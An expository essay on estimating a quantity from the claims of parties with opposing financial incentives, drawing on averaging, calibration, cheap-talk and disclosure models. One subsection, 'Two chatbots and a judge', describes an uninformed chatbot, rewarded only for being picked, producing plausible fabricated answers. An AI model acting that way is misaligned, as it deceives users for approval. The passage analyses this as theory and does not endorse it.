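# Forecasting from the claims of stakeholders with opposing financial incentives

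## What it means to bracket the truth between two interested claims

Between 1976 and 1982, carmakers and regulators in the United States argued over a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in every new car. The carmakers' estimates of an airbag's price averaged $579, in 1982 dollars, while those of regulators, insurers and airbag suppliers averaged $266. A forecaster without engineering data had to estimate the real price from those two figures.

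An interested claim is a statement about a quantity by someone who gains if others believe a higher (or lower) value. Opposing pairs of these claims arise wherever money depends on a number that nobody has yet measured, such as the cost of a pollution rule, the damages a court should award or the abilities of an AI system. A forecaster may naturally assume that the truth lies between the two claims. When is that a good way to forecast, and what should a forecaster do when it isn't?

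"Somewhere between" can mean two different forecasts. One is the midpoint, the average of the two claims, offered as a best single guess (about $420 for the airbag). The other is the whole bracket, from the lower claim to the higher, offered as an interval that contains the truth. In *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982), the US Office of Technology Assessment looked at rival price figures running from under $200 to $1,150 and concluded that the price would probably fall between $250 and $425. That is an interval forecast, though much narrower than the full bracket and towards its lower end. The bracket can contain the truth even when the midpoint is badly wrong, so the two forecasts need separate tests.

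### Bias, noise and shared error

The psychologists Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, treat any estimate of a quantity as a sum of three parts. In symbols:

claim = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the average amount by which a source's claims miss the truth in one direction. Noise, or random error, is the remaining error, which varies from one claim to the next and averages out to zero. A trade association whose cost estimates are $50 too high on average has a bias of +$50, even if one of those estimates is right. Because bias is an average over many claims, nobody can tell from a single claim how much of its error is bias.

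Now take two claims, *L* and *H*, about a true value *T*. The midpoint's error is half the sum of the two errors:

(L + H)/2 − T = ½[(L − T) + (H − T)]

The error in each claim is a bias plus some noise. If the noise in the two claims is independent and of similar size, the noise in the midpoint has a standard deviation about 71% as large as that of either claim. But the midpoint's bias is half the sum of the two biases, which is zero only if they are equal in size and opposite in sign. If one side understates by 10 on average and the other overstates by 50, the midpoint will be 20 too high on average.

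Some of the bias may also be unrelated to the two sides' opposing incentives. Both may rely on the same stale data, or overlook how much cheaper a part becomes once factories have made a million of them. Averaging the two claims cannot remove this shared error, because it pushes both in the same direction.

Three invented cases, all with a true value of 100, show the possibilities.

| Claims | Midpoint | Midpoint's error | Average error of the two claims | Error of the better claim | Is 100 in the range? |
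|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Yes, at the centre |
| 95 and 160 | 127.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 5 | Yes, near the bottom |
| 130 and 200 | 165 | 65 | 65 | 30 | No |

If the true value is 100, claims of 80 and 120 are exaggerated by the same amount, so the midpoint is exact and the range contains the truth. With claims of 95 and 160, one side has exaggerated slightly and the other a great deal. The range still contains the truth, but the midpoint is more than a quarter too high. With claims of 130 and 200, both claims are too high, so the midpoint is too high as well and the range misses the truth. This could happen if both sides started from an estimate that was 65 too high and each slanted its claim by 35 in its own favour.

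A forecaster who sees only the two claims cannot tell whether both sides slanted them equally. Claims of 95 and 160 could come from two equally slanted parties if the truth were 127.5, or from a nearly honest party and a highly self-serving one if the truth were 100. Telling these cases apart takes outside information, above all a record of how far off each side's earlier claims were.

### What averaging guarantees

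*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) makes the best-known argument for the midpoint. It compares the average of two judges' estimates with "the average judge", meaning the expected error from picking one of the two at random. If the judges ever bracket the truth, their average must do better than the average judge over the full set of cases under a convex loss function. A loss function turns an error into a penalty, and it is convex when each further unit of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Absolute error and squared error are both convex.

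The table shows why this holds for absolute error. When both claims lie on the same side of the truth, as 130 and 200 do, the midpoint's error equals the average of their errors. When they lie on opposite sides, their errors partly cancel. For 95 and 160, the midpoint's error is 27.5, while the average of their errors is 32.5. Averaging therefore never does worse than the average judge, and a single case in which the claims bracket the truth is enough to put it ahead overall.

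This guarantee holds, but the benchmark is low, and it does not make the average unbiased. If the biases behind 95 and 160 recur in every dispute, the midpoint will be about 27.5 too high every time, even though it beats the average judge every time. The average also may not beat the better of the two judges. Herzog and Hertwig worked out that it does so only when the worse claim lies on the opposite side of the truth from the better one and has an error less than three times as large. In the pair 95 and 160, the larger error is twelve times the smaller, so anyone who could identify the better claim should have used it. Most forecasters can't, and the case for the midpoint is that it protects them from relying on the 160.

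The weakness of this benchmark is clearer with squared error. The average of the two claims' squared errors always exceeds the squared error of their midpoint by the square of half the gap between the claims, wherever the truth lies. If the claims are 130 and 200 and the true value is 100, the difference is 5,450 minus 4,225, or 1,225, which is the square of 35. It would also be 1,225 if the true value were 1,000. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) makes a similar point about crowds. The median estimate is always closer to the truth than every estimate on the other side of the median from the truth, which is about half the crowd. So a compromise figure's advantage over the typical claimant is poor evidence that the figure is close to the truth.

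### When the range is a calibrated interval

A forecaster is calibrated when stated confidence matches frequency, so that about 90% of the ranges given with 90% confidence contain the truth. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, measure this with a hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the right answer. If someone gives 90% ranges for a hundred unknown quantities and only 60 contain the right answer, that person is overconfident and the ranges are, on average, too narrow.

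Two opposed claims form a range with no stated confidence level. The forecaster has to supply one, using the bracketing rate, which is the share of cases in which the two sources' claims fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the eventual cost fell between the industry's and regulators' estimates in six of their last ten disputes, the range between their current estimates is roughly a 60% interval, regardless of its width.

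Two honest judges whose errors are independent, and as likely to be high as low, will bracket the truth half the time. Real judges can do far worse. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th centuries. The estimates of two different students bracketed the true date in only 17.6% of cases, so the date usually fell outside the range between them. Two guesses by the same student bracketed it 13.6% of the time when the student thought about why the first might be wrong before making the second, and 7.9% of the time when the student simply guessed again. Rates this far below half are a sign of shared error. If one student placed an event too late, the next tended to as well.

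Opposed financial interests should make two claims more likely to bracket the truth, because each side has a reason to push its figure away from the other's, but the effect may be smaller than one would expect. Suppose that the party who wants a low number lands below the truth in 80% of disputes, that the party who wants a high number lands above it in 80%, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. Their claims then fall on opposite sides of the truth in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. For the range between the claims to be a 90% interval, each party would have to land on its own side about 95% of the time. Shared errors, which move both claims in the same direction, lower the bracketing rate further.

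The truth lies between two claims exactly when the error of their midpoint is no larger than half the gap between them. More extreme claims on both sides therefore make the range more likely to contain the truth, but they don't make the midpoint more accurate. Park and Budescu describe an experiment by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler that found this pattern. In it, 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for five quantities up to three months ahead. "Enveloping" pools such ranges by keeping the group's lowest lower bound and highest upper bound. With 20 analysts, the enveloped ranges contained the outcome nearly 100% of the time, too often for a 90% range, and their midpoints grew less accurate as the group grew. Ranges built by averaging the analysts' bounds stayed too narrow. The range between two opposed claims is a kind of envelope around both sides' views. If the claims come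 from the most extreme advocates on each side, the range should usually contain the truth, but its midpoint is likely to be unreliable.

### Errors that people choose

Modern interest in averaging estimates goes back to a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, collected 787 guesses from it at the dressed weight of an ox. Entrants paid sixpence, and the best guessers won prizes. Galton wrote that the judgments were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory and the like". Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected several errors using the original worksheets. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight, and the median was 1,208.

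According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the first explanation that comes to mind for a crowd's accuracy is that individual errors spread evenly around the true value and cancel. This is an assumption about the people guessing, and the mathematics depends on it or something close to it. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median estimate of a growing crowd converges on the truth if its members are independent, alike in their judgment and competent. Competence here means that each person is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the value, and also more likely than not to avoid underestimating it.

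Even honest guessers only partly meet these conditions. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in various foods. Single opinions missed by 91.2 calories on average, averages of two by 74.1 and averages of six by 55.2. If the errors had been independent, unbiased and normally distributed, averages of six would have missed by only about 37. Skewed guesses may explain part of the gap, but some of it is probably error the students shared.

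With interested claims the problem starts earlier, because the errors are partly chosen. A company's engineers may privately expect a device to cost $300 while its lobbyists announce $500. The extra $200 is deliberate, and nothing obliges the company's opponents to shade their own figure by the same amount. How far each side goes depends on what it stands to gain and what it thinks others will believe. In Galton's contest, the prize for accuracy gave nobody a reason to lean either way. Two interested parties will normally be biased in opposite directions, but the biases would be equal in size only by coincidence. Their claims still have some value, since the carmakers presumably knew more than anyone about fitting an airbag to a car, but an interested party fails the competence condition more or less by design.

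It is also doubtful that the two claims are independent. One side can read the other's figure before publishing its own, and each may know how its claim will be used. If the parties know that a regulator will average their claims, either can raise the regulator's estimate by 5 by raising its own claim by 10. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes the economist William Nordhaus as saying that the carmakers had "a very strong incentive to engage in strategic estimates of costs".

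In a large group, taking the median protects against this kind of pressure. Dietrich and List show that nobody can move the median towards their own view by misreporting, as they could with an average. But two claims have no middle value, so any number between them is equally a median. Dietrich and List also mention correcting for judges who lean one way by replacing the median with another quantile, such as the value a third of the way up the list, chosen to offset the lean. That requires many claims and an estimate of their bias, neither of which is available from two opposed parties.

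## What theory says about costless claims from two biased advisers

How much a party distorts its claim depends on what it expects others to believe, and what they believe depends on how much distortion they expect. Game theorists have studied this loop since the early 1980s, mostly for costless claims that the listener cannot check, which they call cheap talk. Checkable evidence and penalties for lying change the results, but cheap talk is the natural place to start because the listener can judge the claims only by what the advisers want.

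### One adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the founding model, in which an adviser knows a quantity and a listener doesn't. In the version that later authors use most, the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible. The adviser wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount *b*, and the listener knows *b*.

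An exact number can't be credible here, because whatever correction the listener applies, the adviser will want to shift the number a little further. Suppose *b* is 0.05. If the listener subtracts 0.05 from the adviser's number, an adviser who expects this will add 0.10. A listener who expects that will subtract 0.10, and the process never settles.

A coarse message can be credible. Suppose the adviser can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and the listener responds to each with a fixed estimate. An adviser who wants a slightly higher estimate would have to send the next message up, which would raise the estimate a lot, perhaps well past the adviser's target. The adviser may therefore do better by telling the truth.

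Jain and Roy (2026) work through an example in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. With *b* = 0.05, the adviser says "low" if the truth is below 0.133, "middle" if it is between 0.133 and 0.467, and "high" if it is above 0.467. The listener's best estimate is the centre of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. An adviser who knows that the truth is exactly 0.133 wants an estimate of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300, so "low" and "middle" are equally good. If the truth were slightly lower, the adviser would prefer "low", and if it were slightly higher, "middle". The same reasoning applies at 0.467. Neither the adviser nor the listener can gain by changing behaviour while the other's stays the same, so this is an equilibrium.

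This indifference at the cut-offs makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. Because the intervals must add up to 1, there is room for *N* messages only if

b < 1 / [2N(N − 1)]

The limit on bias is about 0.083 for three messages and about 0.042 for four, so an adviser with a bias of 0.05 can send three credible messages but not four.

With three messages, the listener's mean squared error is 0.0159, against 0.0833 with no advice, a reduction of about four-fifths. The square root of the mean squared error, a rough measure of the typical miss, falls from 0.289 to 0.126, which is still two and a half times the adviser's bias. Most of the remaining error comes from information the adviser can't credibly convey. If the listener could let the adviser choose the estimate, it would be 0.05 too high every time, which is a smaller error than the one left after asking for advice.

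| Adviser's bias *b* | Most messages possible | Listener's typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.126 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.176 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.247 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.289 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions, and that advice can become more informative as the two parties' interests become closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

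The intervals are also unequal, and the listener learns most when an adviser who leans high says "low". That claim narrows the truth to a range 0.133 wide, while "high" from the same adviser leaves a range 0.533 wide, more than half of all the possibilities. The adviser could just as well use three dollar figures as labels instead of words. If a carmakers' association can claim any figure without consequence, the listener can infer from its $579 only which band the price falls into, and its high figures mark the widest band.

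### A second expert who speaks next

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert. Both experts know the truth exactly and know each other's bias, and each speaks once, in turn and in public. The second expert therefore has no facts to add, and the listener has no independent errors to average out. A second expert can help only by making it harder for the first to mislead the listener.

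Krishna and Morgan first show that full revelation, in which the listener learns the exact truth in every case, is impossible. Suppose both experts want the estimate to be too high, and the listener believes them whenever they agree. The first expert can then overstate the truth slightly, and the second, who also wants a higher number, will agree.

For the same reason, consulting two experts who lean the same way, such as two trade associations that both want a high cost estimate, is never better in this model than consulting only the less biased one. An earlier draft, Krishna and Morgan (1999), gives an example with biases of 0.025 and 0.111. The mean squared error is 0.0083 if the listener asks only the less biased expert and 0.0332 if the listener asks only the more biased one. If each expert thought they were the only adviser, the listener could combine their answers and reduce the error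 to 0.0081. Once they know about each other, though, the best equilibrium that uses both experts' messages has an error of 0.0247, about three times the error from asking the less biased expert alone. The more biased expert's influence pushes all the cut-offs down and leaves a very wide band at the top.

Adding a second expert with the opposite bias does help, unless both experts' biases are extreme. In the draft's construction, the expert who wants a low number speaks first and the expert who wants a high number speaks second. The listener accepts the first expert's number unless the second expert's number is higher by at least twice the second expert's bias, in which case the listener accepts the second number.

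Suppose the truth is 0.60 and the high-leaning expert has a bias of 0.05, and so would like an estimate of 0.65. If the low-leaning expert says 0.60, the high-leaning expert can accept that or object with 0.70 or more. Objecting gains nothing, because 0.60 and 0.70 are equally far from 0.65. If the low-leaning expert says 0.58 instead, an objection needs to be only 0.68, which is much closer to 0.65 than 0.58 is. The high-leaning expert objects and the listener moves to 0.68, which is worse for the low-leaning expert than 0.60. The low-leaning expert therefore does best by telling the truth.

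This works until the truth rises above 0.90. Beyond that point, an objection would have to be higher than 1, which the listener would never believe, so the threat disappears and the listener learns only that the truth lies between 0.90 and 1. Even so, the typical error over the whole range falls to about 0.009, from 0.126 with the high-leaning expert alone. The result doesn't depend on the size of the low-leaning expert's bias, but the listener has to know the size of the high-leaning expert's bias to know which objections to accept.

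The gap at the top also explains why a rebuttal helps. If the low-leaning expert spoke last, the gap would be at the bottom of the range instead. The published paper shows that full revelation becomes possible when a rebuttal gives each expert a turn to check the other.

In this version of the model, an extremist is an expert with a bias of at least 0.5, who prefers the most extreme possible estimate to the true one, whatever the truth is. Consulting two extremists is useless because no believable objection is extreme enough to make either prefer to accept the truth. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger. One extremist can help if the other expert is more moderate and speaks second. With biases of 0.5 downwards and 0.33 upwards, neither expert would reveal anything alone,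 but together they reveal the truth exactly over the bottom third of the range. If the extremist speaks second, the two experts reveal nothing.

### Two claims made at the same time

Opposed parties often publish their figures without waiting for each other. Gilligan and Krehbiel modelled this in 1989 with a legislature that hears from two committee members who have equal and opposite biases. They compared an open rule, under which the legislature may choose any policy, with a closed rule, under which it must choose between a member's proposal and the status quo. According to Krishna and Morgan, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium under the open rule conveys no information when the biases are between 0.25 and 0.5. Better equilibria exist when the biases are smaller. Krishna and Morgan's *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) shows that opposed members can lead the legislature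 to a fully efficient decision under the open rule, but never under the closed one. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports that laboratory subjects playing the members gave useful advice despite their biases.

Two simultaneous reports can reveal everything when both experts report the truth and the listener believes them if they match. The listener's response to reports that don't match keeps the experts honest. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the exact condition this response has to satisfy.

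Suppose each expert has a bias of 0.05, the high-leaning expert reports 0.62 and the low-leaning expert reports 0.60. At least one of them has lied. If the truth is 0.60, the high-leaning expert lied and gains from any estimate between 0.60 and 0.70. If the truth is 0.62, the low-leaning expert lied and gains from any estimate between 0.52 and 0.62. The listener doesn't know which expert lied, so to make both lies unprofitable, the estimate must be 0.52 or lower, or 0.70 or higher. The midpoint, 0.61, would reward whichever expert had lied.

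If both experts know that the listener will react this way, neither distorts their report, so the two reports always match and the listener never has to carry out the threat. The listener learns the truth because two people with opposite motives have named the same number, and there is no range to average. When carmakers claim $579 and their opponents claim $266, at least one assumption behind this equilibrium must be false.

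The threat can work whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible truths. It is odd, though, for a listener who hears 0.60 and 0.62 to conclude that the answer is 0.70, far from both reports. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider the case where nearly matching reports must lead to an estimate near both. In two dimensions, full revelation then becomes impossible, however small the biases are, if the set of possible truths has a smooth boundary and the experts don't lean in exactly the same direction.

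### Advice on several questions at once

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a way to learn everything the advisers know without such a threat, if the question has more than one part. This generally works even when the conflict of interest is very large.

Ambrus and Takahashi use the example of a policymaker who must divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more spent on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants more spent on the military. Neither is biased about healthcare. The policymaker sets education spending using only the right-wing analyst's report and military spending using only the left-wing analyst's report, and healthcare gets the rest. The right-wing analyst wants more money for the military, but can only affect the split between education and healthcare,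 where the analyst agrees with the policymaker. The same holds for the left-wing analyst with the military and healthcare. So neither has a reason to lie, and their two reports determine the whole budget.

Ambrus and Takahashi point out that because spending can't be negative, one analyst can send a report that is incompatible with the other's. For example, one report might call for 70% of the budget to go to education while the other calls for 50% to go to the military. When both analysts have large biases, full revelation is possible only if they lean in similar directions. Otherwise, no response by the policymaker to incompatible reports deters both analysts from lying.

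The method also helps little when two parties are arguing about a single number, such as the price of an airbag. Carmakers and insurers both have reason to mislead the forecaster about that price, in opposite directions. To use Battaglini's idea, a forecaster has to break the question into parts and find some on which each party has no reason to mislead.

### When the experts are unsure

All of these results assume that the experts know the truth exactly, and the results with opposed experts depend heavily on that assumption. Krishna and Morgan note in their draft that full revelation from simultaneous reports breaks down if the experts observe the truth with any error, however small. Two honest experts would then almost never report the same number, so the listener could no longer treat a small disagreement as proof of a lie.

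Glynia (2022), in *Essays on Information Economics*, studies two imperfectly informed experts who speak in turn. Full revelation is impossible there too, but the listener can still recover everything the first expert knows if the experts lean in opposite directions and everyone knows how the errors in the experts' information behave. Glynia also reports a 2017 result by Lu for the case where people know only that the experts' observations are near the truth. The only equilibria that hold up are then close to those with a single adviser, which in the running example would put the listener's typical miss back near 0.126.

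This is the most serious objection to applying the models to real disputes. The models that predict a listener can learn the most from opposed advisers assume the listener knows things that a forecaster usually has to guess. In 1980, for example, nobody knew exactly what a mass-produced airbag would cost, and a forecaster had no good way to tell how far off the carmakers' private estimates were likely to be.

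### Listeners who stop listening

Cheap talk also always has more than one equilibrium. In the babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores everything the advisers say, so the advisers lose nothing by talking nonsense, and the listener is right to ignore them. In another equilibrium, the listener ignores one of the two advisers and treats the other as a lone adviser. When Krishna and Morgan say that an adviser with the opposite bias always helps, they are comparing the best equilibrium with two advisers to the best equilibrium with one.

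In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) warn that a second source can appear to help or hurt the listener depending on which equilibria an author picks. Their model makes lies costly but, like models of costless claims, it has many equilibria, both with one source and with two. They get a clear answer only after applying the same selection rule to both cases.

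One reasonable argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium is that, as Jain and Roy show, the adviser and the listener in the one-adviser game both do better on average with more messages. But they concede that babbling can't be ruled out. A manager and a head office who talk every quarter have a decent chance of developing a shared code, but two lobbies addressing the general public probably don't, so a forecaster can't assume that the figures in either side's press releases follow one.

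### Two chatbots and a judge

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) considers speakers with a different incentive. A person asks two AI chatbots the same question and must pick one to reward. One chatbot has access to the information needed to answer, and the other doesn't but can still produce a plausible answer. Each gains only from being picked, whatever the answer is. Developers also train many chatbots this way, by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer.

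The person knows enough about the subject to reject answers that are too far off. In the best equilibrium for the person, the informed chatbot tells the truth and the uninformed one picks an answer at random, with the same spread as true answers. If only one answer is plausible, the person knows that it is correct. If both are plausible, they are equally likely to be correct, and the person picks the more extreme answer more often. If the person picked each with equal probability, the uninformed chatbot would always give a middling answer, because middling answers are the least likely to look wrong. Favouring the more extreme answer removes that advantage.

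If the possible answers run from −1 to 1 and the person's own rough estimate can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the person learns the exact truth 58% of the time and picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time. Someone with better background knowledge would do better on both counts. The person detects false claims using their own knowledge, whereas in Krishna and Morgan's model the rival expert exposes them. This game also has a babbling equilibrium.

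In the remaining 42% of cases, the person is left with two equally likely answers. If the question is how many people attended a festival, and the chatbots answer 20,000 and 50,000, the single estimate that minimizes expected squared error is 35,000. But that estimate is certain to be wrong, because the truth is one of the two answers. A forecast that reflects the person's uncertainty would give each answer a 50% chance.

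## Evidence that can be checked and lies that cost something

Ticket records would show how many people attended the festival in the last example. They are verifiable evidence, which a party may withhold but cannot falsify, and which models of cheap talk exclude. Most disputes about money involve some evidence of this kind, such as accounts, test results or invoices. Even when nobody can check a claim immediately, lying can be risky, since a company that publishes a false figure may face a lawsuit, a fine or damage to its reputation. Verifiable evidence and penalties for lying both help a forecaster, but adding a second interested party can sometimes reduce the benefit.

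### What silence gives away

Suppose the festival's organiser holds the ticket records and wants sponsors to believe that attendance was high, and any figure from 0 to 100,000 is equally likely. If the organiser publishes nothing, the sponsors might guess 50,000. But an organiser whose records showed more than 50,000 would have published them, so silence must mean a lower figure, and the sponsors should guess 25,000. An organiser with 30,000 would then gain by publishing too, which lowers the sponsors' guess after silence again. The process stops only when the sponsors treat silence as the worst possible news and the organiser publishes whatever the records show. Economists call this argument unravelling. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, trace it to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom (1981).

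The sponsors learn the exact figure from one biased party, without hearing from a rival. This works only because they know that the organiser has the records, wants a high figure and can publish for free. Suppose instead there is a 25% chance that the organiser has lost the records and can't prove the figure. An organiser whose records show less than 33,333 now stays silent, because the sponsors can't tell it from one with no records. Half of all silent organisers are hiding low figures, which average 16,667. The other half have no records, and the best guess for them is 50,000. The sponsors therefore guess 33,333 when an organiser is silent, so an organiser with exactly that figure gains nothing by publishing.

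A cost of publishing has a similar effect. Suppose the organiser certainly has the records but must pay for an audit to publish them, and would accept a guess 10,000 below the true figure to avoid the expense. Organisers with figures below 20,000 then stay silent.

### Rivals and naive listeners

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the listener understands the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject to notice what is missing, because unravelling then brings out the evidence.

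*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes an unsophisticated listener who learns only from evidence that someone presents and infers nothing from silence. Adding a rival advocate is not generally enough to inform this listener. For example, two companies might sell competing painkillers to a patient who would do better with neither. Each would publish a trial in which the other's drug did badly, but neither would publish one in which exercise worked better than both drugs, because both companies want the patient to buy a painkiller.

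Competition can be enough to reveal the truth if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a naive forecaster believes that an airbag will cost $400. If the true cost is $300, the side that wants a low figure will prove it. If the true cost is $500, the other side will. Whatever the mistake, one side gains by correcting it, so the forecaster ends up with the true figure. The forecaster only has to recognise proof, and doesn't need to know what evidence exists or what each side wants.

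Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion for a listener who tries to advance the parties' welfare. Replacing a bad decision with the best one must then benefit at least one party, and that party will speak up. They conclude that in other settings the listener needs both competition between the parties and sophisticated scepticism.

The airbag example assumes that each side can prove the truth. In the real dispute, the carmakers presumably had the best cost data. They could publish it if a forecaster's estimate was too low, but they had no reason to if it was too high. Regulators and insurers had a reason to correct a high estimate but perhaps no proof. A naive forecaster will therefore tend to err in favour of the better-informed side. A sceptical one would ask why a carmaker that complains about a $579 airbag hasn't published a breakdown of the cost.

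Sanesi and Vaccari use verifiable reports as a benchmark, with two sources who both know the facts and have opposing biases. The listener makes the right choice in every equilibrium, so there is no babbling equilibrium.

### Who goes looking for evidence

The parties in these models already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider how to motivate people to look for it. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, an organisation can keep the status quo or move in either of two opposite directions, such as raising or cutting a budget. Evidence for only one direction justifies moving that way, but evidence for both cancels out. The organisation can tie an investigator's pay only to the decision, because outsiders couldn't verify what the investigator found.

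Hiring one person to investigate both sides is expensive if the organisation pays a bonus only when the findings change its decision. Suppose each search costs $1,000 of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. An investigator who searches both sides changes the decision only if exactly one search succeeds, because opposing findings cancel out. This happens 48% of the time. An investigator who searches one side changes it 40% of the time. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be $12,500 to make it worthwhile. The organisation then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work.

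Two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way, are much cheaper. Each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $4,167 is enough to persuade each to search, and the organisation pays $2,000 on average. If each search has at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus will persuade one person to search both sides, because the second search doesn't make a change any more likely.

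This argument for advocates applies to an investigator whose pay depends on the decision, not to a statistician with a salary and a professional reputation for accuracy. In their version, Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or hide evidence. For a forecaster, this suggests that two opposed lobbies may uncover more evidence than a single consultant whose fee depends on the outcome.

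Beniers and colleagues point out that if the case for a higher budget emerges early, the advocate for a cut stops looking, because this advocate can at best restore the status quo, which earns no bonus. The organisation can also pay a bonus for the status quo, but then the advocates earn more than enough to compensate them for their effort. Or it can have the advocates search in turn. In most European countries, spending ministries first make their case for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. This saves money, but it takes longer or produces less evidence. So when one side seems to have lost a dispute early, the evidence for that side may be thin because its advocates stopped looking.

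Advocates also choose which evidence to show. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only some of it. The jury starts out biased and wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

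In an invented example, a jury must estimate what share of a company's heaters are defective, and the true share is 20%. Each percentage point in the jury's estimate adds $625 to the damages. Testing a heater costs either side $100. The plaintiff shows the jury only defective heaters, and the company shows only sound ones. Finding a defective heater costs the plaintiff $500 on average, because only one in five is defective, while finding a sound one costs the company $125. Each side keeps testing as long as another exhibit is worth more than it costs. Both stop after testing 100 heaters, when the jury has seen 20 defective heaters and 80 sound ones. The jury treats these as a random sample and correctly estimates 20%. The estimate matches the true share because the rarer kind of heater costs more to find.

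If the jury starts as though it had already seen 30 sound heaters, the company shows 30 fewer and the estimate is still 20%. If it starts as though it had seen 90, the company shows none and the jury estimates about 15%. The example also assumes that both sides have the same stakes and costs. If each test cost the plaintiff twice as much, the jury would estimate 11%. Adding up both sides' evidence at face value is therefore safer when both can afford to look for it.

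### Whether another party helps

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) presents a more general model in which the parties start out knowing no more than the listener. Each party chooses which studies to run, the studies are free, and the listener sees the results. A party can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. A drug company might prefer that doctors see only a short trial, but if a rival runs a long one, the company can't hide the results.

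Gentzkow and Kamenica find that more competition never makes the possible outcomes less informative, whether it increases because parties stop colluding, new parties join or interests diverge. If two parties have completely opposed interests, any study that hurts one on average helps the other, who will run it, so all the information is revealed. The one technical exception is when a party's gain is exactly proportional to the listener's confidence. That party has no reason to run a study, because no study can be expected to shift a rational listener's confidence in a particular direction.

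But Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that the listener may still end up worse off, because the new studies, though never less informative, may answer different questions from the old ones. The assumption that anyone can run any study for free is also strong. According to *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), a later paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica shows that the effect of competition depends on the information environment, which is roughly what each party can find out and reveal.

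Kartik and colleagues show how costs can reverse the benefit of having a second source. In their model, parties can hide evidence but can't forge it, and may have none. According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), informed parties in most earlier models of this kind all hold the same information, but Kartik and colleagues assume that each party draws its evidence independently. If neither publishing nor hiding evidence costs anything, adding a second party doesn't change what the first one discloses, and the listener gains from having two sources.

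If publishing is costly, adding a second party makes the first disclose less. In the festival example, organisers who had to pay for an audit stayed silent below 20,000. Now suppose a newspaper has a 50% chance of finding and printing the real figure. For an organiser with 40,000, paying for the audit is as good as having the sponsors guess 30,000. Staying silent is worth the same on average, because the newspaper may print 40,000 and otherwise the sponsors will guess 20,000. Organisers with figures below 40,000 therefore stay silent. The sponsors' typical miss doubles, from about 2,600 to about 5,200, even though they have gained a perfectly accurate source. Kartik and colleagues report that adding a party can also hurt the listener when the two parties have opposite biases.

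When hiding evidence is costly, a second source has the opposite effect and makes hiding less attractive. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road-safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that risks such a fine will hide evidence only if its silence leaves people with too favourable a view, and it expects any further information to correct that view. The theorem behind both results, from Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Information Validates the Prior* (2021), is that when two people disagree, each expects new information to move the other, on average, towards their own view.

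### Lies with a price

Many claims fall between cheap talk and proof, because a false one is possible but costly. Sanesi and Vaccari study two sources who both know a quantity exactly, such as a product's net benefit, and report it at the same time. The listener then approves or rejects the product, and should approve it if the net benefit is above zero. One source, the supporter, wants even some harmful products approved, while the other, the opponent, wants even some beneficial ones rejected. Each can lie, at a cost that rises with the distance between the report and the truth.

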